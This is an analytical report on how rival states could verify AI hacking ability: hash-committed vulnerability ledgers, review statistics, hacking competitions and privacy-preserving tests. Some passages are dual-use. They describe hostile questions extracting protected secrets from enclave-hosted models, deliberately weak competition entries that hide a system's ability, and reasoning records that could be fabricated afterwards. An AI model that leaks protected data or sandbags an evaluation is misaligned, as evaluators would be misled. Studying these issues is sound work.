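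Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an entry. The hashed document has a fixed layout, so everyone who hashes it gets the same result. Its fields include the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw and a hash of the proof of concept. None of the listed fields is a random value. To guess a sealed report, an outsider would have to reproduce a long free-text description character by character, which is probably infeasible. But the secrecy depends on how long and unpredictable each report is, and Anthropic leaves a field empty if it lacks the information when it computes the hash. Adding a random value would protect short reports as well as long ones.

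The dates are a bigger weakness. In May Anthropic wrote that the ledger allowed a finding's existence and commitment date to "be proved without revealing its content". By November it had added that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Readers therefore have to trust Anthropic for the date, just as B would have to trust A's website in the PostRelay example. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a company that sells data on software flaws, notes that Anthropic updates the ledger only in infrequent batches. For many entries, the first date an outsider can confirm may be weeks after the listed commitment date.

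Outsiders can repair much of this. Each update carries a single hash computed from all of its data. Anyone who saves that hash somewhere with a reliable date can later show whether that version's 7,349 entries have been altered. People already keep partial records. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a public security mailing list on 23 May, the day after the dashboard appeared, recorded the dashboard's headline figure of 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects.

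Anthropic has a better answer to selective revealing. It never removes a hash from the ledger, and it marks dropped entries as withdrawn or duplicate, so readers can count the failures. But if Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, readers never see what it was.

### How many of the flaws are real

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it claimed to have found thousands of serious flaws but published details of very few. As part of its evidence, it cited a manual review of 198 of the model's reports, in which outside contractors agreed with the model's severity rating 89 percent of the time. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published in April on Schneier on Security, security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the published examples a "highlight reel" and pointed out that nobody outside knew how often the model raised false alarms. They added that Aisle, a security company,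 had reproduced many of the examples with smaller public models.

The number 198 was not the weak point. Had Anthropic drawn the reports at random, the margin of error would have been

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{198}} \approx 0.044,$$

or about four percentage points either way. That is precise enough for most purposes. The trouble was that readers did not know how Anthropic had picked the 198, and that agreement about severity does not measure how many of the model's thousands of other reports were wrong.

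By November the outside firms had reviewed 32 times as many findings, and Anthropic was publishing counts for each stage.

| Count on 2 November 2026 | What it covers | Whose judgement it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 37,966 | Every distinct crash or suspected flaw | Anthropic's models |
| 6,376 | Candidates that outside firms reviewed | Anthropic, which passed them on |
| 6,009 | Reviewed candidates that the firms called real | Six security firms |
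| 5,087 | Findings that maintainers received, in 680 projects | Anthropic and the firms |
| 629 | Reported findings with a patch released since | The projects' maintainers |

VulnCheck judged these numbers harshly, counting 217 fixes, only 15 more than in early September, although Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 candidates since then. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries in the same way. Of these, 4,866 had been reported to maintainers but were still open, 193 had not yet been reported by Anthropic, 217 were fixed, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 were withdrawn. The open and fixed entries total 5,083, within four of Anthropic's own count of reported findings.

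The two counts of fixes differ because they measure different things. Cornelißen (2026) compared them in *Glasswing*, on the German site KIberblick, and found that the 217 are the part of the 629 that the ledger marks as fixed. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers have released a fix since receiving the report, whether or not they replied. Its policy is to withhold technical details for a while after a patch, so the ledger entries for many of the other 412 probably haven't been updated yet. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck ends its article by advertising its own products. He runs a small bug-finding service, so he has a stake in the argument too.

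VulnCheck also misread the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws first. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw it had already listed under another entry, and it cut some of its totals in November after finding many of them. The duplicates still weaken the claim, because they made up more than a fifth of the ledger and the 37,966 candidates probably include many as well.

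The firms judged 94.2 percent of the findings they reviewed to be real, and this figure needs the most care. They reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates, and Anthropic sends them the most serious-looking ones first, so the reviewed candidates are not a fair sample of the other 31,590. The rate also includes flaws that somebody else had already reported and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. That is one reason the firms confirmed 6,009 findings but only 1,862 reached maintainers through the firms. Another is that Anthropic has confirmed more flaws than it has had the capacity to report.

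The remaining 3,225 reported findings went directly to maintainers without the firms' check, and the results look worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he assessed, he rejected 19, confirmed six as minor and had not yet decided on nine, according to VulnCheck. Curl is among the most carefully inspected programs, so its rejection rate may be unusually high. Still, the case shows how much the rate depends on who does the checking.

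Most of this argument is about whether Glasswing helps defenders, but B cares about what the model can do. For that purpose the slow rate of fixing hardly matters, because a flaw is real even if the maintainer is too busy to fix it. The patches are the best evidence, because maintainers have no reason to change their code to please Anthropic. As a useful outside check, VulnCheck searched the public catalogue of software flaws (CVE, for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and found 442 entries that credit Anthropic. Neither side of the dispute doubts that the models have found hundreds of real flaws.

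But a patch doesn't always show that the AI found the flaw first. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, a VulnCheck article from June, Garrity found several cases in which the fix seemed to predate Anthropic's report. In one, Aisle had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. The model may still have found these flaws independently, but the evidence for that comes from its owner.

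### What a revealed flaw leaves open

Suppose A commits to 50 flaws in front of B, reveals all of them a few months later, and every one is real. B now knows that somebody on A's side had 50 real flaws by the date of the commitment.

B does not know that an AI found the vulnerabilities, because skilled people also find zero-days and brokers sell them. A large number of vulnerabilities is some evidence that an AI found them. If a good human researcher needed two weeks for each flaw, the 6,009 that the firms confirmed for Anthropic would represent about 230 years of work, and a company that secretly did it by hand would need a large hidden staff. But a state's intelligence service may well have such a staff, and at that rate one person could find 50 flaws in about two years. To believe that the model found the vulnerabilities, B needs to watch it work on targets that A has not seen before,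 as in a contest with set tasks.

B also cannot tell how much help the model had. Anthropic's account of its AES attack is unusually open about this. The model at first declined to try, saying that the cipher was too well studied. One researcher then sent a few messages of encouragement, typing errors included, and the model wrote about a billion tokens over the following days. Anthropic put the cost at roughly $100,000 and published the messages along with the model's reasoning at the key moment. Anyone can check the mathematics of the attack, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for how the model reached it, and a state that wanted to look stronger could invent a similar account. Publishing the model's reasoning does not solve this, because another model could write such a record afterwards.

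The failures are also missing, because A commits only to the findings it chooses. A model that finds 50 flaws in 60 attempts is much more dangerous than one that finds 50 in 60,000, since the second would need an expert to sort through the false alarms. Anthropic also commits selectively. It gives a hash only to findings that it has reported or plans to report, and more than 30,000 candidates have none. It does publish the total number of candidates, but readers would also need to know the amount of code searched and the money spent to work out what each real flaw cost.

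Many real flaws are also of little use to an attacker. A proof of concept may only crash a program, while a working attack has to make the program do what the attacker wants, often despite defences the maker added to prevent this. Anthropic's public list includes a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets a stranger run code on the machine without a password, and a wolfSSL flaw that merely lets a program read slightly too far into memory. VulnCheck found that real attackers had used only two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. Others may be exploitable too, but attackers already have plenty of flaws to choose from and may prefer familiar ones. If A wants credit for the ability to attack, it has to reveal working attacks, and it gives up more by doing so. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks, compared with two for its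 previous best model.

Finally, the method can show only the minimum that A's model can do. However many flaws A reveals, B doesn't learn how many A has kept, and A would naturally keep the best ones. If A reveals none, its model may find nothing, or A may prefer to use what the model finds.

### Paying with part of the stock

Publishing hashes without ever opening them would not prove that A has found any flaws, because A could have hashed any text. A might still prefer to do this, since a flaw loses value once it is revealed.

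There is a compromise that cryptographers call cut and choose. A commits to 100 reports and sends B the hashes. B picks ten of them at random, and A has to open those ten. The hashes look alike to B, so it cannot aim for the most valuable reports, and A cannot know in advance which ones B will pick. If 30 of the 100 reports were fakes, the chance that B would pick ten genuine ones is

$$\frac{\binom{70}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.023.$$

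So if all ten turn out to be real, B can be fairly sure that A has at least 60 more. A gives up the ten flaws it revealed, but B still doesn't know where the others are. This quantifies the strategists' proposal that a state should reveal one flaw so that its opponent will infer that it has others.

The scheme has two weaknesses. A could fill its list with minor flaws that it would not miss, so the two sides need to agree beforehand on what counts, for example only flaws that let an outsider run code on a named kind of system. A's stock of secret flaws also shrinks as other people find the same ones. That probably happens faster now because many organisations are running capable models over the same popular software. The OpenSSL flaw that Aisle fixed first shows how a secret flaw can lose its value while its holder is still deciding what to do with it.

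### A claim without publication

On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, warned that AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He said his agency had heard about it from its American partner through classified channels. He did not identify the algorithms, and referred questions about who had found the weaknesses to the NSA.

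On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics of some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They said there was no immediate threat to the public.

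The secrecy made the claim hard to interpret even for people who believed it. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published research on a theoretical quantum attack against the newer kind of cryptography, and outsiders could not tell at first whether the warning was about that. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

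The US government has good reason to be convinced, because the companies reported the weaknesses to it and worked closely with it, and its own cryptographers could test them. Britain was at least briefed. When Whitehouse called the discovery valid, he may have meant that British mathematicians had checked it or that they trusted the Americans who had. Ordinary people in allied countries have to rely on government testers and on what the parties did next. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, and few companies would take on that expense and disruption to support a bluff.

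A rival government has much less reason to believe the claim. Everyone who vouched for it is either American or a close ally of the United States, and all of them gain if foreign adversaries think American AI can break codes. The agencies also wanted organisations to switch to the newer cryptography long before the discovery. Whitehouse used the discovery to argue that Britain's existing deadlines were not optional, so a suspicious rival could see it as a convenient way to push the switch. The expensive changes are better evidence than the statements, but a rival could attribute them to the older worry about quantum computers.

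The announcement may still have helped a rival by giving it a reason to search the mathematics of older, widely used algorithms and to expect that an AI model can find a weakness there. If the rival's own search succeeds, it will be convinced, and the American companies will no longer be the only ones who know about the weakness.

Anthropic and OpenAI's statement contained no hash. They could have made the claim easier to check later, without revealing more, by including a hash of a full description of the attacks and a random value. After the world had replaced the affected cryptography, they could have published the description and the random value, and anyone could then have confirmed what the companies knew on 5 December.

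With some attacks, a state (A) could convince a rival (B) immediately and still keep the method secret. B generates a new key on a computer that has never been online, keeps the private half, and sends A the public half and a message. If A returns a valid signature for that message without the private half, A can break the scheme. B learns which scheme A can break but not how, and can repeat the test as often as it likes. This works only if the attack is practical. Mythos Preview's attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody yet uses, cut the estimated work of recovering the smallest size of key from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$, which a computer can manage. The AES attack is a real advance but would fail such a test, because nobody can collect the $2^{105}$ messages it needs. If the weaknesses announced in December are equally impractical, a rival could not confirm them this way.

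## Public hacking competitions as proof of ability

When State A reveals a flaw, it chooses which one, and State B must rely on A's account of how the model found it. In a hacking competition, an organiser chooses the tasks and checks the results. Most competitions use "capture the flag" puzzles, in which players prove they have broken in by finding a hidden string of text (the flag). In live exploitation contests, players attack commercial products in front of judges.

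### What an organiser can control

If organisers write new tasks and keep them secret until the event starts, A gains nothing by buying flaws from a broker or training its model on the answers. Limits on time and computing power let B estimate how much of each a success took. If the organisers enforce a ban on human help, B can tell that the AI system did the work rather than human hackers. Judges decide whether an attack worked. The organisers also know how many tasks they set, so they can publish the failures that a state leaves out when it reveals only its discoveries.

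A gets one try at each competition, so it cannot run 20 batches in private and show B the best. It can still choose among competitions. Suppose its system succeeds 30 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, and A enters ten competitions of 20 tasks under ten company names. The chance that at least one entry scores 10 or more is

$$1-(1-0.048)^{10}\approx 0.39.$$

So B should count only the entries that A told it about beforehand.

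### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems that searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), gives the fullest account. Some of them work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team.

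The organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, modelling them on old ones, so that language models could not recall the answers from training. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to submit an input that triggered it, which earned up to two points. A repair earned up to six points. Slow answers lost up to half their points, and frequent wrong answers lowered a team's score.

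Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for commercial language models, and the final lasted about 143 hours. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 percent) and repaired 43 (68 percent). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37 percent and repaired 25 percent. The finalists also found 18 real, unplanted flaws. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 such flaws in the competition's records.

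Even an accurate count of failures depends on careful organisers. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives a total of 70 planted flaws and says the teams found 77 percent of them. DARPA later corrected the total to 63.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to the slides, this is the cost per success, counting each input that triggers a flaw, each repair and each other correct answer from any team. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successes, many of them for the same flaws. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws found gives about $6,600 per flaw, which is closer to what B would want to know.

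Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 9.6 for the last-placed team. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps to how reliably the systems ran. Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. The last-placed system stopped when its main scheduling computer ran out of memory. A low score might therefore reflect an outage rather than weak ability, and Zhang and colleagues could not separate the two.

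The tasks also varied in how much they revealed about AI. Zhang and colleagues ran a standard fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail, and it found 34 of the 63 flaws without a language model. The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, and those are the best evidence of what AI added.

DARPA required finalists to publish their systems. Four did so on the day of the results, and DARPA promised to release the tasks and records too. It then offered $1.4 million for using the systems on important software, and by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 packages, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the published code was mostly the software around the models. About 94 percent of the teams' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose weights never left the companies' control. An organiser can therefore use a competition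 to test what a model does without holding its weights.

### Competitions in 2026

In CyberArena, AI systems attack each other. Researchers from UC Berkeley and other institutions paired 12 models with agent software and ran 466 matches, according to the Chinese technology news site 机器之心 (*网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始*, 2026). Over three 20-minute rounds, each system tries to steal flags from its opponent's services while repairing its own. Repairs carry over to the next round, so an attack that worked once may fail later. Stealing flags, protecting them and keeping the services running count equally, so a system can't win by switching everything off. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with 68.5.

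The models did much worse against an opponent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve the same 30 of the 40 tasks when nobody was defending the target. By the third round of real matches on those tasks, they captured only 52, 37 and 35 percent of the flags, respectively.

Competitions that include people can compare AI with human skill, but the comparison depends on whether people or the AI did the work. In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box gave AI-assisted and human-only teams the same 36 tasks. The best human-only team solved all of them and the best AI-assisted team solved 32, although the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster (Pogorelec, 2026, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*). At Codegate in Seoul in July 2026, an AI system came 18th in the final against human teams (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람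 넘기엔 아직*).

Many organisers don't say whether players may use AI. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, asked the organisers of a beginners' event about their policy. The organisers replied that language models didn't help much and that no policy was needed. The researchers' own agent later solved 20 of the event's tasks in under ten minutes. The top team at Insomni'hack, a Swiss event, used AI to solve 27 of 30 tasks. One of the other three involved a game on a physical console, and another required players to trick the organisers in person.

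Live exploitation contests are a harder test because the targets are real products. At Pwn2Own Ireland in October 2026, a random draw set the order of more than 60 entries, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026). Entrants revealed 98 different zero-days and won $1,262,000, according to Gibson's *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (2026). But entrants prepare their attacks before they arrive, and a working attack looks the same whether a person or a model found the flaw, so success at Pwn2Own is strong evidence that a team can attack a product but weak evidence that its AI can.

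China's government is directly involved in some competitions with AI entrants. China's internet regulator and the Henan provincial government oversaw the tenth Qiangwang Cup, held in Zhengzhou on 28 and 29 November. The hosts included Information Engineering University, a military institution. 郑州晚报's *十载筑强网 AI来参战 第十届“强网杯”32支战队郑州巅峰对决* (2026) reported that 3,206 teams entered and 32 reached the final. For the first time, the final included a mode in which people and AI agents attacked and defended together, and notaries supervised all of it. The newspaper gave the number of online-round prizes but no scores.

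In August, a Hong Kong government office and the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a state research institute, helped run a competition for AI agents. It drew 290 teams, and the 40 finalists deployed agents in simulated attack and defence, according to 中国网信杂志's *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026). That report included no scores either. A foreign government could learn from these two reports that China is recruiting people who build hacking agents, but not how good the agents are.

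The West Lake competition for students in Hangzhou has the most useful rules for B. Players can reach the tasks only through an API, and there are far more tasks than people could solve by hand. The speed required and the number of tasks discourage human help even when nobody can watch the players. Finalists must also demonstrate their systems, undergo a code review and answer experts' questions, according to 徐 (2026), in *首次引入AI“队友”参赛 第九届西湖论剑大赛报名启动*.

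### What a win can hide

State A may keep its best system out of a competition. DARPA (2024) required teams to publish their systems to take part in the final, which would rule out any system that A wanted to keep secret. Even without that requirement, A could enter an older model or play badly on purpose, so its rival B learns almost nothing from a bad result.

A win also may not demonstrate any one country's ability. Team Atlanta combined Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, and used models that any customer could rent, so its victory did not show that the US government had an ability that others lacked. But a company's winning attack can be useful to its government. In 2018 a researcher at the Chinese company Qihoo 360 won a prize at China's Tianfu Cup for an attack on the iPhone. MIT Technology Review reported in 2021 that Chinese intelligence had used the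 attack against Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw.

Familiar tasks can inflate a model's score. CyberArena built 14 of its 40 tasks from earlier competitions and 26 from publicly known flaws, so the models it tested may have read about some of them in training. AIxCC's handwritten flaws were less likely to have appeared in training, though they were still modelled on old ones. This matters less if A claims it can attack ordinary businesses than if it claims it can attack a rival's military network, because well-known kinds of flaw threaten businesses far more.

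AIxCC also gave its systems the source code and asked for inputs that triggered flaws, such as crashes, whereas an intruder usually has to find exposed machines, get into one, collect information and move to others. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentCyberRange* that most public tests leave out this sequence. Defenders make the task harder still, as the CyberArena results show. Results can also depend on the setting. In *ARENA* (Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026), two defensive agents detected attacks equally well until the researchers changed the format of the monitoring data, and then their results diverged. That experiment tested defence, but B should be just as careful about assuming that an attacker's skill carries over to a different network.

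### A competition between State A and State B

Suppose A and B ask a neutral country to host a competition in which A's system tries to break into each of 20 simulated networks like Zero Energy. A could keep the model in its own data centre and connect remotely, or bring it to the venue on its own computers.

If A uses the link, B sees commands arrive but not who typed them. A success is then evidence of the least A can do as a state, but not of what its model can do alone. Time limits help less than they do at West Lake, because one attack on such a network can last many hours, long enough for skilled people to do much of the work. If all 20 attacks ran at once, A would need 20 hidden teams of people to fake the result, which a large state might manage. Faking 500 would be much harder, and running them would cost only about $84,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, but the host would have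 to build 500 networks different enough that one solution wouldn't work on all of them.

If A brings the computers to the venue, observers can cut off outside communication and check who touches the keyboard. But A would then have to guard the weights in a foreign building.

Either way, A would want to limit who saw the record of the attacks, since it could reveal new flaws. Other countries would then have less to check.

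Both states also have to trust the host. It could leak the tasks to A, or choose tasks that A's system was bad at. To guard against a leak, B could write the tasks itself and publish their hashes before the event. A would then need proof that B's tasks were solvable. CyberArena dealt with a similar problem by keeping a vulnerable and a repaired version of each service and checking that a sample attack worked only on the vulnerable one.

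Most of the time and money goes into organising the competition. AIxCC took two years, involved more than 100 organisations, and offered $29.5 million in prizes. A and B would not need prizes, but they would need to agree on the tasks, the host and the rules before the first attack.

### A shared picture of what?

Open competitions might help rivals by giving everyone the same facts. In August 2026, Chinese agents held the top two places on CyberGym, a public test created at Berkeley, with success rates of 93.1 and 91.2 percent, according to *中国智能体位列国际AI安全基准榜前二* (江, 2026). CyberArena ranked American and Chinese models under the same rules. Governments can read the same results and, where the tasks are public, rerun the tests themselves instead of relying on each other's claims.

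Competitions are limited as proof of ability because they show only what people choose to enter. Intelligence services do not enter their secret tools, and companies can hold back unreleased models. The Qiangwang Cup is also a national event, so its organisers learn more about the entrants than foreign governments do.

The objection is right that competition results don't show the most a rival can do, but they do establish a useful shared minimum. After CyberArena, every government should assume that its rivals can at least match the public models in the table and may do better. GPT-5.6 Sol led CyberArena in November, but newer OpenAI models far outperformed it on Zero Energy a few weeks later.

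## Answering one question about a secret model and nothing else

A hacking competition reveals more than the score. Anyone with the full record of State A's attacks could identify any new flaws they exploited, and A's system receives every task the organisers wrote. State B needs only the answer to one agreed question, such as whether A's system succeeds at least 10 times in 20.

Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that agreed parties learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing more. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) defines it by rules set in advance about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. A system has it to the extent that it enforces those rules. In a secret ballot, the public learns how many votes each candidate received but not how anyone voted. The handler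 of a sniffer dog learns whether a bag contains explosives without seeing what else is in it.

If A were fully open, it would publish its weights or its attack records. B could check everything, but it would also have a copy, and A could not control what B did with it. Trask and colleagues call this the copy problem. Secrecy avoids the problem but leaves B with only A's word. A confidentiality agreement lets the recipient see the material and sets penalties for misusing it. That works between companies because a court can award damages, but no court could make a rival state delete its copies of the weights. Under structured transparency, B never receives the weights, so A does not have to rely on B's promise not to misuse them.

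A also can't give B only the part B needs, because that part is hard to trust without the rest. A driver's licence shows a name and address to anyone who only wants to check the holder's age, but a birth date cut from the card would not be credible proof. Trask and colleagues call this the bundling problem. Similarly, an entry in A's attack record for gaining administrator control proves little without the commands that came before it, and those commands reveal the flaw. A and B could ask a third party to read everything and report the result, but then someone would have to oversee the third party.

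### Five parts, in a letter and in a test

Trask and colleagues break the problem into five parts and illustrate them with a letter. Each of the five has a counterpart in the test of A's model.

| Part | In a letter | In the test of A's model |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope hides the text from postal workers. | Whoever runs the test sees neither A's weights nor B's 20 networks. |
| Output privacy | The writer leaves out anything the reader should not learn. | B cannot work back from the answer to A's methods, flaws or weights. |
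| Input verification | The signature shows who wrote it. | B knows that the system is the one A committed to, and A knows that the networks are the ones B committed to. |
| Output verification | An unbroken wax seal shows that nobody tampered with it. | Both know that the agreed scoring program ran on that system and those networks. |
| Flow governance | The letter travels in a safe, and only the recipient knows the combination. | Neither state alone can change the question, repeat the test or take anything else out. |

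Verification conflicts with privacy because B would like to look inside A's machine to make sure that nobody is secretly typing the commands, and that machine also holds the weights. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can ease this conflict by letting B check a computation without seeing its inputs. But they don't provide output privacy, so if the agreed answer itself reveals too much, even perfect encryption of everything else won't help.

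### How the choice of question decides what leaks

The answer to "does the system succeed at least 10 times in 20?" gives B at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. If B already thinks that "yes" has probability $p$, the answer gives it on average

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is one bit when $p$ is 50 percent, but only 0.47 bits when B is already 90 percent sure.

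Further questions add up quickly. There are 21 possible scores, from 0 to 20, and five yes-or-no answers can distinguish $2^5=32$ cases. Suppose that A's system scored 13 and B keeps moving the threshold:

1. At least 10? Yes, so the score is between 10 and 20.
2. At least 15? No, so it is between 10 and 14.
3. At least 12? Yes, so it is 12, 13 or 14.
4. At least 13? Yes, so it is 13 or 14.
5. At least 14? No, so it is 13.

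Other questions reveal more in a single answer. If B asks which of the 20 networks A's system broke into, there are $2^{20}$ possible answers, or about a million. If B asks how the system did it, the answer may run to millions of tokens and include unpatched flaws.

A one-bit answer can still reveal something important. Suppose B has privately discovered a flaw in a common mail server and builds all 20 networks so that the only way in is through that flaw. B would learn from a "yes" that A's system can find the flaw or already has information about it. A therefore has good reason to want a say in how B builds the networks, for example by agreeing on a recipe that a computer uses to generate them at random.

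A and B can limit what leaks in several ways, each with a cost in accuracy.

Limiting the number of questions limits what B learns, since $k$ yes-or-no answers give B at most $k$ bits. With a single question, though, B cannot distinguish a system that scored 10 from one that scored 20. The limit also has to cover B's allies, since they could each ask about a different threshold and compare answers.

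Even if B can ask only one question, the answer can be reliable, because it can be based on any number of attacks. The system with a 30 percent success rate, which reaches 10 successes in 20 attacks about 5 percent of the time, would reach 50 in 100 only about once in 45,000 such tests. B still gets a single "yes" or "no", but can trust it much more. The longer test requires 80 more attacks and, if B wants a fresh network for each, 80 more networks.

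**Added noise.** Trask and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which adds measured amounts of randomness to a result so that there is a strict limit on what anyone can infer from it. Formally, for any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ that should be hard to tell apart, and any answer,

$$\Pr[\text{answer}\mid x]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{answer}\mid x'],$$

where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means more privacy. Suppose that the scoring machine gives the true answer three-quarters of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. Then "yes" is three times as likely when it is true as when it is false, so $\varepsilon=\ln 3\approx 1.1$. The system with a 30 percent success rate now gets a "yes" with probability $0.048\times0.75+0.952\times0.25\approx0.27$. Its chance of a misleading pass has risen from about 5 percent to 27 percent.

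Noise also works only alongside a limit on questions. If B could ask the same question 15 times and the machine drew new randomness each time, the majority answer would be right about 98 percent of the time. Neither state can control the randomness, because it could then choose the errors that suit it. Noise is a poor fit for one high-stakes answer between rivals. It is better suited to a census, where a researcher wants an average over thousands of people and no single person's answer matters much.

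**Agreed thresholds.** A and B can fix the threshold in writing beforehand, so that B can't move it. But A then knows exactly what it can get away with. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) makes this point about warhead inspections, where a host who knows the thresholds also knows which kinds of cheating the inspectors will miss. This does little harm to a lower-bound claim, since a system that does just enough to score 10 really can score 10. It defeats the test of an upper-bound claim, because A only has to hold its system's score down to 9.

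A will also be cautious about the threshold because luck affects the score. A system with a true success rate of 50 percent reaches 10 out of 20 only 59 percent of the time, whereas one with a 70 percent rate does so 98 percent of the time. A will therefore agree only to thresholds well below what it thinks its system can do, so the result will show B less ability than the system really has.

### When the test is secret too

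In most discussions of AI testing, the developer has the secrets and the tester wants access. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that this misses half the problem. They say that a privacy problem exists when one side needs something that the other wants to keep private, and a mutual privacy problem when this is true in both directions. If $P$ is what a side keeps private and $R$ is what it requires from the other, then between A and B

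$$P_A\cap R_B\neq\varnothing\quad\text{and}\quad P_B\cap R_A\neq\varnothing.$$

A wants to hide its weights, architecture, training methods and the exact version of its model. B needs to know that A has not swapped versions, and it would like a version without trained-in refusals. Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. For example, an arbitrary serial number can identify a version without describing it. It is harder to decide whether a tester should see the probabilities behind each token, because they reduce the number of runs needed for a precise result but can also reveal details of the architecture.

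The first thing testers keep secret is their questions. ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, has a "semi-private" set of puzzles and another that no outsider sees. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the testers used only the semi-private set on OpenAI's o3 model because testing a model that runs on its owner's servers means sending the questions to those servers.

In cyber, the test may also contain state secrets. B would learn the most by testing the model on a copy of a network it cares about. If B copies its own military network, A gets a map of B's defences. If B copies one of A's networks to find out how A's defences would hold up, A learns that B's spies have been inside. The test might include attack techniques that B has never used in public.

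An attack on a network is a long exchange in which every command gets a reply. If the model runs in A's data centre and the network in B's, A can record the whole network as its model explores it, and B can record every command, including any that exploit a new flaw. Protecting both sides requires running the model and the simulated network together in a place neither state can see into, and releasing only the score. Small pilots have tried this with secure enclaves.

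As in a competition, A also needs proof that B's tasks are solvable. B's own sample attacks could run inside the sealed environment before the test, so A learns that each network can be broken into, but not how.

### A model as an inspector that forgets

A simple program can count successes, but B may have questions that call for judgement, such as whether an attack would have worked against a network with human defenders, or whether the record shows signs of a person at the keyboard. A human expert could read A's records and answer, but would then know A's secrets for life. A language model could read the same records, answer, and be switched off. Harack makes the general point that both sides can inspect code down to the last byte and confirm that it keeps nothing beyond what the job requires, which is impossible with human inspectors.

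In 2025 Shumailov and colleagues proposed using a capable model as a trusted third party that keeps no memory between tasks. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a working version by running three small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion weights each, in secure enclaves. In one experiment the model read a private document containing names, places and dates that it had to protect, while other people asked it about the rest of the text.

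Secure hardware alone did not protect the secrets, because the models' answers revealed them. Questions designed to extract the secrets succeeded every time against two of the three models and 59 percent of the time against the third. Duddu and He then trained each model to withhold protected details even when they deliberately disturbed its internal calculations, which cut the success rate to between 12 and 21 percent. Adding a second model to check each answer and rewrite any that still revealed secrets cut the rate to between 1 and 3 percent.

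| Measure | Without the defences | With both defences |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets extracted by hostile questions | 59–100% | 1–3% |
| Quality of answers (1 is perfect) | 0.64–0.81 | 0.62–0.80 |
| Time per answer | 2–3 seconds | 11–12 seconds, or about 40 if rewritten |

The models lost up to about five percentage points on unrelated general-knowledge tests. Duddu and He also padded short answers so that every answer used the same number of tokens. Longer answers take longer to write, so an outsider could otherwise learn something about an answer's contents by timing it.

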